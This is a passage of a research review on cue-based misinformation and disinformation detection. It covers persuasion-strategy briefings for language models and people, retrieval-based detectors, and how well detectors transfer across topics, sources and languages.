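The briefing in the prompt is based on 214,646 claims that 236 fact-checking organisations had examined. A language model listed the persuasion tactics in each claim, and two researchers consolidated these into 48 strategies in 13 groups, such as authority, social proof and appeal to fear. The briefing defines the groups, gives the share of claims that use each, and describes which groups tend to occur together.

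The researchers wrote a separate reminder that a persuasion strategy describes how a writer communicates a claim, not whether the claim is true. They noted in it that writers of true claims also cite experts and stir emotion, then asked whether the claim is accurate and ended with the advice to "Reserve skepticism for claims that are both strategy-laden AND factually implausible."

The main experiment tested GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, on 280 claims about later events. Forty were true and came from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false ones. GPT-4o mini played 50 people, whose profiles came from a survey of Americans, and rated every claim as each of them under five conditions. When given the strategy briefing, it named the strategies in a claim before rating it.

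The *discernment gap* is the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones. In the table, AUC measures how reliably the model ranks true claims above false ones.

| Briefing | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.682 |
| A question about whether the claim is accurate | 0.77 | 0.666 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 | 0.686 |
| Strategies only | 1.61 | 0.818 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 | 0.812 |

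For GPT-4o mini, most of the improvement came from the strategies. Adding the reminder widened the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims by another 0.45 points but left the AUC unchanged, so it did not put more pairs of true and false claims in the right order. With the full briefing, the average rating rose from 4.03 to 4.69 for true claims and fell from 3.25 to 2.63 for false claims.

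Guo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The ratings below cover the 40 true claims and the 105 false ones for which this model said it had no factual basis to judge.

| Briefing | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| A question about whether the claim is accurate | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Reminder only | 5.45 | 4.17 | 1.29 |
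| Strategies only | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.40 | 3.44 | 1.96 |

Strategy knowledge alone helped another model, but it halved the gap between Gemini's belief in true claims and its belief in false ones. It lowered Gemini's belief in true claims by 0.44 points without lowering its belief in false ones, and the AUC dropped from 0.680 to 0.602. When the prompt also included the reminder, a few sentences about what the strategies do not prove, Gemini's gap was the widest of the five conditions.

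The briefing can mislead, possibly because it gives the frequency of appeals to authority in the fact-checked claims, about 65%, but not in true ones. The corpus could hardly supply the second figure, since fact-checkers rated only 4% of its claims true. If appeals to authority are just as common in true claims, they are no evidence either way, but a model given only the first figure could easily treat them as a warning sign.

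The gains look larger than they would be elsewhere because of how the false claims were produced. GPT-4o wrote all 240 of them, in equal numbers under five sets of instructions, and four of the five told it about persuasion strategies. It therefore wrote 192 of the false claims with the same kind of knowledge that the briefing gives the evaluator. The true claims are mostly plain statements about dates, numbers and names, such as the count of electoral votes in the 2024 US presidential election, so an evaluator could do well on this set by treating persuasive claims as false. The researchers acknowledge that their result may not extend to misinformation written by people.

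The paper's narrow confidence intervals measure only how much the ratings vary across the 50 profiles. All the ratings come from one underlying model and one set of 40 true claims, so a different set of 40 true claims could shift the gap by more than the intervals suggest.

### The same briefing for people

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 adults in the United States to one of the same five conditions. People in the two strategy groups read the briefing and practised spotting strategies in three claims. Everyone then rated 20 claims from the same set, 7 true and 13 false, and reported how familiar they had been with each topic.

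| Briefing | People | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 |
| A question about whether the claim is accurate | 154 | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Reminder only | 155 | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 |
| Strategies only | 140 | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 |
| Strategies and reminder | 145 | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 |

People without any briefing were already about as discerning as GPT-4o mini with the full briefing. The full briefing widened people's average gap by 0.23 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.58), so the experiment did not establish an average benefit. Reliably detecting a difference of this size (0.15 standard deviations) takes about 700 people per group, and these groups had about 150.

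The briefing did seem to help with unfamiliar topics, where it widened the gap by 0.42 points (interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. A preregistered test of whether the effect depended on familiarity was clearly significant across the five conditions ($p = 0.0004$). The 0.42 gain is less certain, because its interval almost reaches zero and participants rated their familiarity only after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers.

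In the two strategy groups, 85% of participants finished, compared with 92% in the other groups. Those who finished may have been more patient or more motivated. Allowing for this possible bias, Guo and colleagues put the average gain between 0.05 and 0.43 points, a range that does not account for chance. People with the full briefing also spent a median of 33 minutes on the task, compared with 26 for those without a briefing, so some of the benefit could come from the extra effort.

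Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups. Participants who learnt the strategies without the reminder showed no sign of Gemini's loss, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. One reason may be that people made little explicit use of what they had learnt. Only 4% of their explanations for their ratings of false claims named a strategy from the full briefing, up from 1% without a briefing.

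### Persuasive texts that are true

A detector that treats persuasion as a warning sign may flag honest advocacy, and fact-checkers need to know how often. PCoT's published results do not show this, because they give F1 scores without separate figures for recall and false alarms. False alarms could even have increased as F1 rose from 0.711 to 0.815. For example, if PCoT caught 92% of the disinformation and the ordinary prompts caught 65%, these scores would imply that the share of credible texts wrongly flagged had almost doubled, from about 10% to 18%.

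PCoT's F1 was 0.847 on the texts in which the models found persuasion. With that score, it could have wrongly flagged anywhere from none to a quarter of the credible texts in that group. If precision and recall were equal, it would have wrongly flagged about 11% of them. Under the same assumption, in a feed of 1,000 texts with 50 pieces of disinformation, PCoT would catch about 39 persuasive pieces of disinformation and wrongly flag about 72 credible texts that use persuasion.

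PCoT's verdicts seem to depend on the persuasion labels. With the plain instruction, manipulative wording has an average correlation of 0.65 with PCoT's verdict and 0.57 with the true class. The figures are 0.56 and 0.46 for simplification, and 0.54 and 0.48 for attack on reputation. If PCoT's mistakes were unrelated to the labels, its verdicts would correlate with them less strongly than the true class does. Its mistakes must therefore tend to be persuasive texts that it wrongly flags or plainly worded falsehoods that it misses. Modzelewski and colleagues did not publish the same correlations for the ordinary prompts, so the models may have had this tendency before PCoT.

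None of PCoT's ablations adds a reminder like the one Guo and colleagues wrote. Gemini's results suggest trying it, since it adds only a few sentences and turned a harmful briefing into a helpful one. The results do not show that a reminder would keep a model from doubting a persuasive text that is true, because the true claims in that experiment were plainly worded. Gemini's confidence fell even in those claims when it was given the strategies without the reminder, and it might fall further for a truthful but angry post about a poisoned water supply.

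A direct test would use a plain and a persuasive version of every true and false claim, much as Phillips and colleagues did with headlines for human readers. If a briefing lowered belief in the persuasive true versions more than in the plain true ones, the difference would measure the briefing's harm to honest writers who argue with emotion.

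## Tests on new topics, sources and genres

A trained detector, unlike a prompted language model, can overfit its labels and fail when the news changes. To measure this, Modzelewski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on about 40,000 texts from CoAID, ISOT and ECTF, which cover COVID-19 and political news. They tested it on the MultiDis and EUDisinfo articles, all published from 2024 onwards. Its F1 was 0.485, about what a detector would get by flagging every article as disinformation.

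On the same articles, the five language models scored between 0.649 and 0.808 with ordinary prompts and between 0.783 and 0.877 with PCoT. On average, the models with ordinary prompts achieved two-thirds of PCoT's improvement over BERT. The comparison is a little unfair to BERT, because the researchers tuned only two of its training settings, using texts from the three familiar datasets. They also didn't give BERT any persuasion cues, so the test can't show whether cues would have improved its scores.

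### How the split changes the score

Most published scores come from a random split, which assigns each text to the training or test data by chance. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) notes that the two sets then have similar distributions, so features peculiar to the dataset help a model on both. Other splits remove some of these shared features.

| How researchers choose the test texts | What is new to the detector | What training and test data still share |
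|---|---|---|
| At random | Individual texts | Topics, sources, period and collection method |
| By date | Recent events | Sources and collection method |
| By source | House styles | Topics and often the collection method |
| One topic left out | The subject matter | Often the sources and the collection method |
| From another dataset | Usually all of these | Sometimes the same outlets or even the same articles |

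How the data are split can greatly affect a detector's score. On Weibo-20, the macro F1 of Zhang and colleagues' text-only BERT fell from 0.900 with a random split to 0.722 when the test posts were the newest ones.

*Truth over Tricks* also describes a harsher test. A classifier labels each text with a surface factor, and the researchers split the data by the combination of that factor and the true-or-fake label. For example, if the factor were anger, fake texts could be the angry ones in training and the calm ones in the test. A detector that relied on anger would then do worse than chance.

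Testing a model on a second dataset is less strict if the two datasets overlap. Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, suspect that shared articles explain why one earlier study found almost no drop in performance between datasets when most others found a large one. *FakeZero* (2025) describes one precaution, giving each text a short digital fingerprint and removing near-duplicates before training.

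### What a dataset gives away

Hoy and Koulouri's own experiment shows how a random split can hide a classifier's reliance on recognising sources. They trained on NELA, in which each article takes the reliability rating of its publisher, and drew 285 articles from each of 168 sources. Only about 21,000 of these were still usable, or roughly 125 per source. With ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine-tenths of the data and tests on the rest in rotation, nearly every test article comes from a website that is also in the training data. A classifier that recognised the websites and had learned their labels would be right almost every time.

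Fine-tuned BERT scored 1.00 in this test, but the researchers had kept all the text on each web page, including any menus and footers, which may have made websites easy to recognise. They then tested the same classifier on links shared on Facebook that outside fact-checkers had rated one by one, where it had an accuracy of 0.68.

Agency datelines are a simpler example. The genuine articles in ISOT come from Reuters, and many open with a city name followed by "(Reuters)", so a classifier can identify them from the dateline alone. Deleting the dateline doesn't remove the agency's style, such as its frequent attribution and restrained wording. This style can affect cues too, because a lack of anger in ISOT is partly a sign that Reuters wrote the article.

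Length can mislead a detector in either direction. *Variation between Credible and Non-Credible News Across Topics* (Francis, 2024) cites a study in which fake articles were shorter than real ones, but in two of Nikolaidis and colleagues' nine corpora the target texts were almost twice as long as the others. Length also affects any cue that records whether a technique appears anywhere in a text. If 5% of sentences contain loaded language, about 40% of ten-sentence texts and 87% of forty-sentence texts will have the cue. A detector trained on data where the false texts are longer would associate loaded language with falsehood even if both classes used it equally often per sentence.

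To filter out such misleading clues, *Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching* (2020) selects features with a statistical method for reducing confounding in observational studies. It reports better transfer than its baseline.

### The same cue on different subjects

Disinformation on different subjects uses different persuasion techniques, so a dataset without artefacts wouldn't solve the whole problem. In *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) ran a persuasion classifier over disinformation about Islam, COVID-19, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They kept 16 of the 23 techniques, dropping those that made up less than 2% of the classifier's training labels.

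For each technique they compared its share $p$ in one subject with its average share $q$ in the other three, using the odds ratio

$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

A value of 1 means the technique is as common in that subject as elsewhere. These are some of the results, rounded to two significant figures.

| Technique | Islam | COVID-19 | Climate change | War in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casting doubt | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
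| Loaded language | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.67 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.66 | 0.66 | 3.4 | 0.41 |
| Appeal to authority | 0.03 | 0.46 | 11 | 0.28 |
| Repetition | 10 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Guilt by association | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9.5 |
| Appeal to hypocrisy | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 19 |

Doubt and loaded language are the most widespread persuasion techniques. Each makes up more than 20% of the techniques in every subject, except that loaded language falls to 11% for climate change. The more specialised techniques vary with the narrative. War disinformation accuses NATO of breaking its word and links Ukraine to the Nazis, and 28% of its sentences labelled as guilt by association contain the word "Nazi".

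Climate disinformation appeals to scientific authority, often by citing the UN's climate panel or NASA. Leite and colleagues analysed disinformation on this subject with LIWC, which counts words in psychological and grammatical categories. Appeals to authority in these texts tended to use long, formal sentences with many numbers and few words such as "because". Exaggeration was associated with words about certainty, morality, politics and anxiety. Doubt and conversation killers varied less between subjects. The same technique can therefore have different wording in different subjects, which makes it harder for a labeller trained on one subject to find it in another.

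Some of these contrasts may come from differences in genre. The war texts are articles, many translated by GPT-4o, while the texts about Islam come from social media. The climate results come from only 254 sentences with about 300 labels in total.

Leite and colleagues also left out all trustworthy texts, so the table shows how common a technique is in disinformation but not how well it separates disinformation from honest writing. Honest climate reporting, for example, also cites the UN panel. Even so, differences this large between topics are enough to make a learned weight unreliable on a new topic. Suppose appeals to hypocrisy occur in 30% of false war articles and 5% of true ones. A detector trained on these articles learns to multiply the odds of disinformation by 6 when the cue is present and by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, when it is absent. In climate texts the cue is rare, so it detects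 almost no disinformation, and its absence lowers the odds for nearly every text by about a quarter.

Francis compared 41,172 credible and non-credible articles on five topics and found that some cues change direction. She measured only the first 400 tokens of each article, which limits the effect of article length. The differences below are in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

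| Feature | More common in credible news | More common in non-credible news |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative style | Economy (0.87) | Health (0.41) |
| Overt persuasion | Sports (0.30) | Entertainment (0.45), health (0.42) |
| Adjectives | Sports (0.43) | Economy (0.71) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a rule that treats narrative style as a sign of credibility, with its cut-off halfway between the credible and non-credible averages for each topic, would be right about 67% of the time on economic news. On health news it would be right only about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Verbs of speaking, such as "say" and "claim", can be a sign of careful sourcing, and they marked credible articles about the economy (1.20) and health (0.67), but they were more frequent in non-credible sports news.

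Dense, informative prose was the most consistent feature. It indicated credible news on every topic except the economy, where it made almost no difference. The credibility labels are again based on the publisher. There are only 13 publishers, and one of the non-credible ones is a satire site. Some of the reversals may reflect which outlet supplied which topic.

### Examples with a similar emotion: RAEmoLLM

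If a cue's weight doesn't transfer, a detector can use the cue to look up comparable texts instead. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RAEmoLLM*, do this with emotion. They tested the idea on three collections:

- AMTCele has 980 news articles on seven topics, half of them fake.
- PHEME has 6,425 tweets about nine news events, sorted into rumours and other tweets. Some of the rumours turned out to be true.
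- COCO has 2,581 tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, which either spread a theory or only mention one.

EmoLLaMA, a language model trained to rate emotion, scored every text. The table shows the difference between the classes in standard deviations, calculated from the published means and variances. A positive number means the emotion is stronger in fake news, rumours or conspiracy tweets.

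| Emotion | AMTCele | PHEME | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | +0.40 | +0.22 | +0.44 |
| Joy | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| Anger | +0.60 | −0.33 | +0.19 |
| Sadness | +0.34 | −0.03 | +0.08 |

Fear and joy differ in the same direction in all three collections, though only modestly. Anger, the strongest signal in AMTCele, reverses direction in PHEME. One likely reason is that tweets about a police shooting or terrorist attack include a lot of angry opinion that isn't rumour, while many rumours are unemotional updates about what the police have confirmed.

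RAEmoLLM compares the 4,096 numbers that EmoLLaMA's last layer produces for a text with those for every text from the other topics. It puts the four most similar texts and their labels into a prompt, and a language model then classifies the new text. One version also includes a score for how positive or negative each text is. For AMTCele and PHEME, each topic or event was the test set in turn. For COCO, the researchers held out three conspiracy theories.

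The table gives weighted F1.

| Detector | AMTCele | PHEME | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.532 | 0.721 | 0.636 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 0.693 | 0.594 | 0.467 |
| Mistral 7B, four random examples | 0.689 | 0.623 | 0.729 |
| Mistral 7B, four with similar meaning | 0.690 | 0.672 | 0.777 |
| Mistral 7B, four with similar emotion | 0.740 | 0.679 | 0.790 |
| Mistral 7B, similar emotion and printed scores | 0.772 | 0.692 | 0.793 |
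| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.881 | 0.623 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4o, four random examples | 0.877 | 0.677 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o, four with similar emotion | 0.888 | 0.699 | 0.833 |

Examples with a similar emotion raised Mistral's score by five to six points over random examples on every collection, but GPT-4o's by only one to two points. The largest reported gains, up to 31 points, come from language models with one to seven billion parameters that did poorly with random examples.

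The better test of emotion is RAEmoLLM's comparison with examples of similar meaning, found with RoBERTa. Choosing examples by emotion scored 5.0 points higher on AMTCele, but only 0.7 higher on PHEME and 1.3 higher on COCO. Even these gains may not be due to emotion, because EmoLLaMA's 4,096-number encoding of a text surely also carries information about topic and style. Finding examples with SentiBERT, a different sentiment model, gave about the same results as RoBERTa.

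The results by topic on AMTCele point to a further problem. These are Mistral's scores.

| Topic left out | Random examples | Similar emotion and printed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.459 | 0.861 |
| Education | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| Politics | 0.436 | 0.642 |
| Sports | 0.676 | 0.837 |
| Entertainment | 0.725 | 0.850 |
| Business | 0.722 | 0.797 |
| Celebrities | 0.749 | 0.735 |

The method improves every topic except celebrities, the only one from a different source. For the other six, crowd workers wrote the fake articles by altering genuine ones. When the detector is tested on technology, it still trains on fakes that the same kind of worker wrote to the same instructions about topics such as sports or education. None of its training articles come from the same source as the celebrity news, which is from online magazines, and there the gain vanishes. Leaving out a topic therefore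 didn't remove the artefact of how the researchers had made the fakes. The six smaller topics have only 80 articles each, but the pattern is consistent across them.

On seven of the nine PHEME events, fine-tuned BERT beat Mistral prompted with similar examples and emotion scores, so BERT transferred better than the emotion-based method. The main exception was an event with 229 rumours and only four non-rumours, where BERT scored 0.199 and Mistral 0.613.

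### Three readings of one text: RAAR

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RAAR*, extend the idea from emotion to sentiment, meaning and writing style. For each text, RAAR retrieves two labelled examples per perspective from other topics. In training, three copies of a language model each write an analysis from one perspective, and a fourth combines them into a verdict. If the verdict doesn't match the known label, the models revise their reasoning until it does. The researchers train a smaller model, Qwen3, on the successful chains of reasoning, then improve it with reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct answers.

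They deliberately chose hard test domains, where GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek had struggled: celebrity news in AMTCele and four of the nine PHEME events. For COCO they used the same three theories as before, plus unrelated tweets. The scores are macro F1.

| Detector | AMTCele | PHEME | COCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDFEND, the best older cross-domain method | 0.630 | 0.420 | 0.662 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3 14B, no examples | 0.736 | 0.365 | 0.610 | 0.570 |
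| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner, no examples | 0.832 | 0.495 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| RAEmoLLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.803 | 0.525 | 0.758 | 0.696 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner with RAAR's examples | 0.868 | 0.509 | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| RAAR 14B | 0.842 | 0.535 | 0.759 | 0.712 |

RAAR raises its base model's average score by 14 points, but the gain on PHEME is doubtful. Macro F1 on PHEME rose from 0.365 to 0.535, while accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.1%. This could happen if the base model sometimes gave unusable answers and the averaging counted them as a third class with a score of zero. A coin toss would score about 0.48 on these tweets, so none of the detectors learnt much about them. RAAR beats DeepSeek with the same examples by 0.7 points, although it is a far smaller model.

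Removing the sentiment analysis from the 8B version lowered the score on celebrity news by 2.6 points, or about 13 of 500 articles. The paper reports this drop as 0.26 in its text but 0.026 in its results table. The same change raised the score on PHEME by 0.3 points and did not affect the score on COCO. Removing the analysis of meaning lowered the celebrity news score by 2.2 points and raised the COCO score by 1.3. Replacing the retrieved examples with random ones lowered scores more, by 3.1 points on average.

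In the same paper, the average similarity between a text and its closest matches was 0.99 with RoBERTa's encodings, whether or not they had the same label. The examples chosen for similar meaning were thus nearly interchangeable, which weakens the comparisons between emotion and meaning both here and in RAEmoLLM. A better search by meaning might have beaten a search by emotion.

RAAR's mistakes also suggest that it relies on writing style. It classified an article about a rumoured celebrity pregnancy as fake, apparently because of its tabloid style, although the dataset labels the article as legitimate. It also sometimes classified conventionally written fakes as genuine.

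### Do explicit cues lose less than encodings?

Hoy and Koulouri compared encodings with simple style features in the same experiment. The 34 style features in the table, such as sentence length, the share of nouns and punctuation use, are explicit but are not persuasion, emotion or role cues. The Facebook test used equal numbers of true and fake articles.

| Detector | Accuracy on NELA | Accuracy on Facebook links | Loss in points |
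|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1.00 | 0.68 | 32 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 29 |
| Word frequencies, neural network | 0.99 | 0.70 | 29 |
| Style features, random forest | 0.93 | 0.73 | 20 |
| Style features, gradient boosting | 0.89 | 0.73 | 16 |

The style features' scores fell far less, mostly because they started lower. On the new data they led by two to five points, though these scores came from the best of several algorithms. With logistic regression, the same features scored 0.66. Counting advertisements and links on the page added about a point. The untrained version of Llama scored 0.50, no better than guessing, so a prompted model's advantage on new material seems to depend on its size.

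Gradient boosting on style features made more balanced mistakes than BERT. It caught 73% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged 27% of the true ones, while BERT caught 82% and wrongly flagged 47%.

A detector can also avoid some mistakes by not classifying texts when its confidence is low. In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection* (2022), this raised F1 by 0.1 to 0.2 on fake-news datasets, but someone still has to check the skipped texts.

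PASTEL provides the strongest evidence for explicit cues, since it far outscored RoBERTa on datasets RoBERTa hadn't been trained on. But PASTEL also relies on a large language model, and its best signals mostly concern sourcing rather than persuasion or emotion.

Luo and colleagues' ExTax allows a closer comparison because it adds cues to the same kind of encoding as its baseline, RoBERTa-large. ExTax's macro F1 was 16 points lower on articles, mostly from unfamiliar datasets, than on posts from familiar ones. RoBERTa-large's was 17 points lower, so the cues hardly reduced the loss. The articles and posts differed in both genre and topic, and genre alone can matter. *FakeZero* cites tests in which models trained only on news prose lost up to eight F1 points on social media text.

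Encodings can also transfer fairly well. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a direction in a language model's internal activity to separate false claims from true ones. Moving this direction between LIAR and FACTORS, two datasets of short factual statements, reduced accuracy by only 5 to 10% of its original value, and larger models tended to lose less. The direction from a third dataset, whose claims depend on retrieved documents, transferred less well. How researchers collect and label texts may therefore affect transfer as much as the choice between cues and encodings.

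## Tests in other languages

A change of language can affect both how people argue and how accurately cues are labelled. Modzelewski and colleagues tested PCoT only on English datasets and left other languages for later work. Luo and colleagues tested ExTax on five datasets that are mostly English and concern Western politics and health. They warn that the ways people persuade, and the typical heroes and villains, may differ elsewhere.

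### Similar combinations, different frequencies

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, whose briefing improved GPT-4o mini's judgement, provides the broadest evidence on cue use by language. It draws on 214,646 fact-checked claims from January 2019 to April 2024 in 51 languages, most often English (31.6%), Arabic (13.7%), Spanish (10.6%) and Hindi (7.5%). GPT-4o read each claim in its original language and named up to five persuasive tactics.

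Guo and colleagues measured how often each pair of the 13 strategy groups appears in the same claim. With at most five labels per claim, the labels compete for places, so a plain comparison with chance would make most pairs seem to avoid each other. The researchers instead calculated the count to expect if each claim kept its number of labels and each strategy its overall frequency. The score for a pair is

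$$\log_2\frac{\text{observed count}}{\text{expected count}},$$

which is 0 for a pair that occurs as often as expected and 1 for a pair that occurs twice as often.

In each of the fifteen languages with at least 3,000 claims, conspiracy theories occur with appeals to fear and with fabricated information more often than expected. The median correlation between a language's 78 pair scores and those of the whole corpus is 0.83, and the lowest is 0.63, for Tamil.

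The median of 0.83 overstates the similarity between languages, because it compares each language with the whole corpus, which includes that language's own claims. When Guo and colleagues compared the languages with one another, the median was 0.70, or 0.77 after a correction for sampling noise. Among political claims alone, the uncorrected median was 0.50. GPT-4o also labelled the claims in every language, so any tendency to add "appeal to fear" whenever it finds a conspiracy theory would make the languages look alike.

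The frequencies differ much more. The table shows the percentage of claims that use each strategy group. "Consistency" covers tactics that exploit what the audience already believes, such as cherry-picking facts.

| Strategy group | English | Arabic | Spanish | Hindi | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | 61.5 | 80.2 | 60.2 | 77.5 | 48.6 |
| Authority | 65.9 | 60.5 | 66.8 | 62.0 | 66.7 |
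| Appeal to fear | 30.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 19.5 | 45.2 |
| Consistency | 32.0 | 14.2 | 27.1 | 19.3 | 34.6 |
| Conspiracy theory | 5.7 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 10.2 |

Arabic claims use more emotional appeals than German ones but fewer than half as many appeals to fear. This doesn't show that the two cultures differ, because emotional appeals vary about as much between topics (from 39% to 84% of claims) as between Polish (39%) and Arabic (80%). The claims in each language also depend on what its fact-checking organisations chose to check.

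Fact-checkers rated 76.3% of the claims in the corpus false, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. That makes about 9,200 true claims, with only about 250 in Polish if the share is the same there. The frequencies in the table pool all three verdicts, so the figure of 80% for Arabic can't show whether emotional appeals separate true from false claims in that language. A separate count for true claims would still be a poor guide to honest writing in general, since fact-checkers usually check only claims that look doubtful or important.

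### Why the cut-off fails when the weights survive

Suppose the cues of a detector occur independently of one another within each class. If cue $k$ appears in a share $p_k$ of false texts and a share $q_k$ of true ones, the best classifier is the familiar $\sigma(w \cdot c + b)$ with

$$w_k = \ln\frac{p_k(1-q_k)}{q_k(1-p_k)}, \qquad b = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_k \ln\frac{1-p_k}{1-q_k},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of disinformation among all texts. Each weight depends only on an odds ratio, which compares false texts with true ones. The constant $b$, which sets the cut-off, depends on the frequencies themselves.

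Suppose a detector uses four cues in two invented languages, A and B, and half of the texts in each language are disinformation. In language A, each cue appears in 60% of false texts and 30% of true ones. People write more emotionally in language B, where each cue appears in 80% of false texts and 53% of true ones. The odds ratio is about 3.5 in both languages, so each cue has a weight of about 1.25 in both. In language A, $b$ is −2.24, and the best rule flags texts with at least two cues. In language B, $b$ is −3.42, and the best rule flags texts with at least three.

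| Language and rule | False texts caught | True texts wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at least two cues | 82% | 35% | 74% |
| B, at least two cues | 97% | 73% | 62% |
| B, at least three cues | 82% | 36% | 73% |

A detector that uses the rule set for language A flags nearly three-quarters of the honest texts in language B. The cues still rank texts almost as well in B, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.80 in A, so changing the cut-off restores nearly all the lost performance. A corpus of only false claims would not reveal the problem, because the four cues are independent among false texts in both languages and the pair scores would be zero in both.

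Correcting the detector for a new language takes few labelled texts. With 100 true texts from that language, researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell 73% from 36%. The correction also works when cues shift in opposite directions, as emotional appeals and appeals to fear do between English and Arabic, provided that each cue's odds ratio stays the same. If the odds ratios change as well, the detector needs new weights, and learning those takes far more labelled texts.

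### Detection experiments outside English

In the experiments described so far, Zhang and colleagues gained little from the emotion of the Chinese posts themselves, and Nikolaidis and colleagues' persuasion features clearly worked in German but hardly worked in Spanish.

The closest multilingual evidence concerns malicious intent, which is related to persuasion. Modzelewski and colleagues replaced PCoT's persuasion step with an analysis of intent, and also tested this approach on about 500 EUvsDisinfo texts in each of six languages. They used the same five language models and three prompts as in English. About half of the texts were disinformation, so labelling every text as disinformation would give an F1 of about 0.66.

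| Language | F1, ordinary prompts | F1, with intent analysis | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.794 | 0.911 | 11.7 |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.828 | 14.5 |
| Estonian | 0.716 | 0.892 | 17.6 |
| French | 0.611 | 0.749 | 13.8 |
| Polish | 0.709 | 0.846 | 13.7 |
| Russian | 0.619 | 0.735 | 11.6 |

The average gain is almost 14 points, compared with about seven on English articles. Knowledge described in English thus seems to help with text in other languages, including Estonian, for which there is little training data. But the larger gain may be due more to subject than to language. The English articles cover COVID-19, American politics and other topics, whereas all six sets in other languages concern pro-Kremlin disinformation. One of the five intents in the prompt is undermining international alliances, and its definition gives the example of portraying NATO as an aggressor, so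 the prompt comes close to describing the disinformation in these six sets.

These stories may also have been in the models' training data. The EUvsDisinfo articles predate the models' training cut-offs, and the EU publishes its verdicts online. Repeating the test on articles published after the cut-offs, as the researchers did in English, would show how much this exposure affects the results.

Polish datasets could support a direct test of cues. An earlier Polish corpus labels both disinformation and the intentions behind it, but according to Modzelewski and colleagues its creators reported only simple baselines for detecting intent. *POLygraph* (2024) presents a Polish fake-news dataset whose annotators recorded whether a text was persuasive and whether it aroused positive emotions, negative ones or none. They also recorded whether they agreed with the text, so researchers could check whether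 "negative emotion" mostly means disagreement. One question, about the purpose of the text, would be unsafe as a cue because "disinformation" is a possible answer, which would give the detector the judgment it is supposed to make.

A 2023 Arabic competition treated detecting persuasion techniques and detecting disinformation as separate tasks, and *Mavericks at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2023) describes entries for both. Success at each task doesn't show that detecting persuasion techniques would improve disinformation detection. The same limit applies to a 2025 competition in Slavic languages, which covered persuasion techniques in parliamentary debates and social media, as *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* reports.

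### Train, translate or prompt

A team building a detector for a new language can train it on labelled texts in that language, translate the texts into English, or use a model that has seen no labelled examples in that language. Researchers have tried all three, but on different tasks and data, so the approaches can't be ranked yet.

In *EUvsDisinfo*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on the text alone, without cues. They built their dataset from the EU database's reports. The disinformation articles are the ones the reports debunk, and the trustworthy articles are the ones the reports cite in reply. The full dataset has 18,249 articles in 42 languages. For the experiment, they kept the 14 languages with at least 25 articles and a minimum balance between the classes, and trained on all 14 together. A multilingual version of BERT reached an average macro F1 of 0.83,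 and XLM-RoBERTa reached 0.82.

Multilingual BERT had a macro F1 between 0.83 and 0.92 for German, Spanish, French, Polish and Russian. It scored one to ten points higher than the large models with the intent analysis, although the measures and test texts differ. The random split also favoured the trained detectors, because Sputnik and RT alone supplied 27% of the disinformation.

The scores for languages with few articles are very unreliable. Finnish has 30 articles, about three in each test round, and its score of 0.66 has a standard deviation of 0.30.

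Translation has so far served mainly to label cues. Leite and colleagues compared disinformation on four subjects using a RoBERTa-large classifier trained to recognise persuasion techniques on data translated into English. The classifier ranked first on the leaderboard that stayed open after the 2023 competition. GPT-4o translated the war articles from 41 other languages before the classifier labelled them. Translation gives the classifier far more examples of each technique than one language could supply, but it can lose what a cue measures. The Russian word *karateli*, for example, recalls the punitive units of the Second World War, while the literal English "punishers" does not. For narrative roles, the team that translated its training data won in Portuguese and Russian but did badly in Hindi.

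*Legend at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2023) describes experiments on Polish and Russian news in which multilingual models generally labelled persuasion techniques better than monolingual ones. Whether they also detect disinformation better is an open question.

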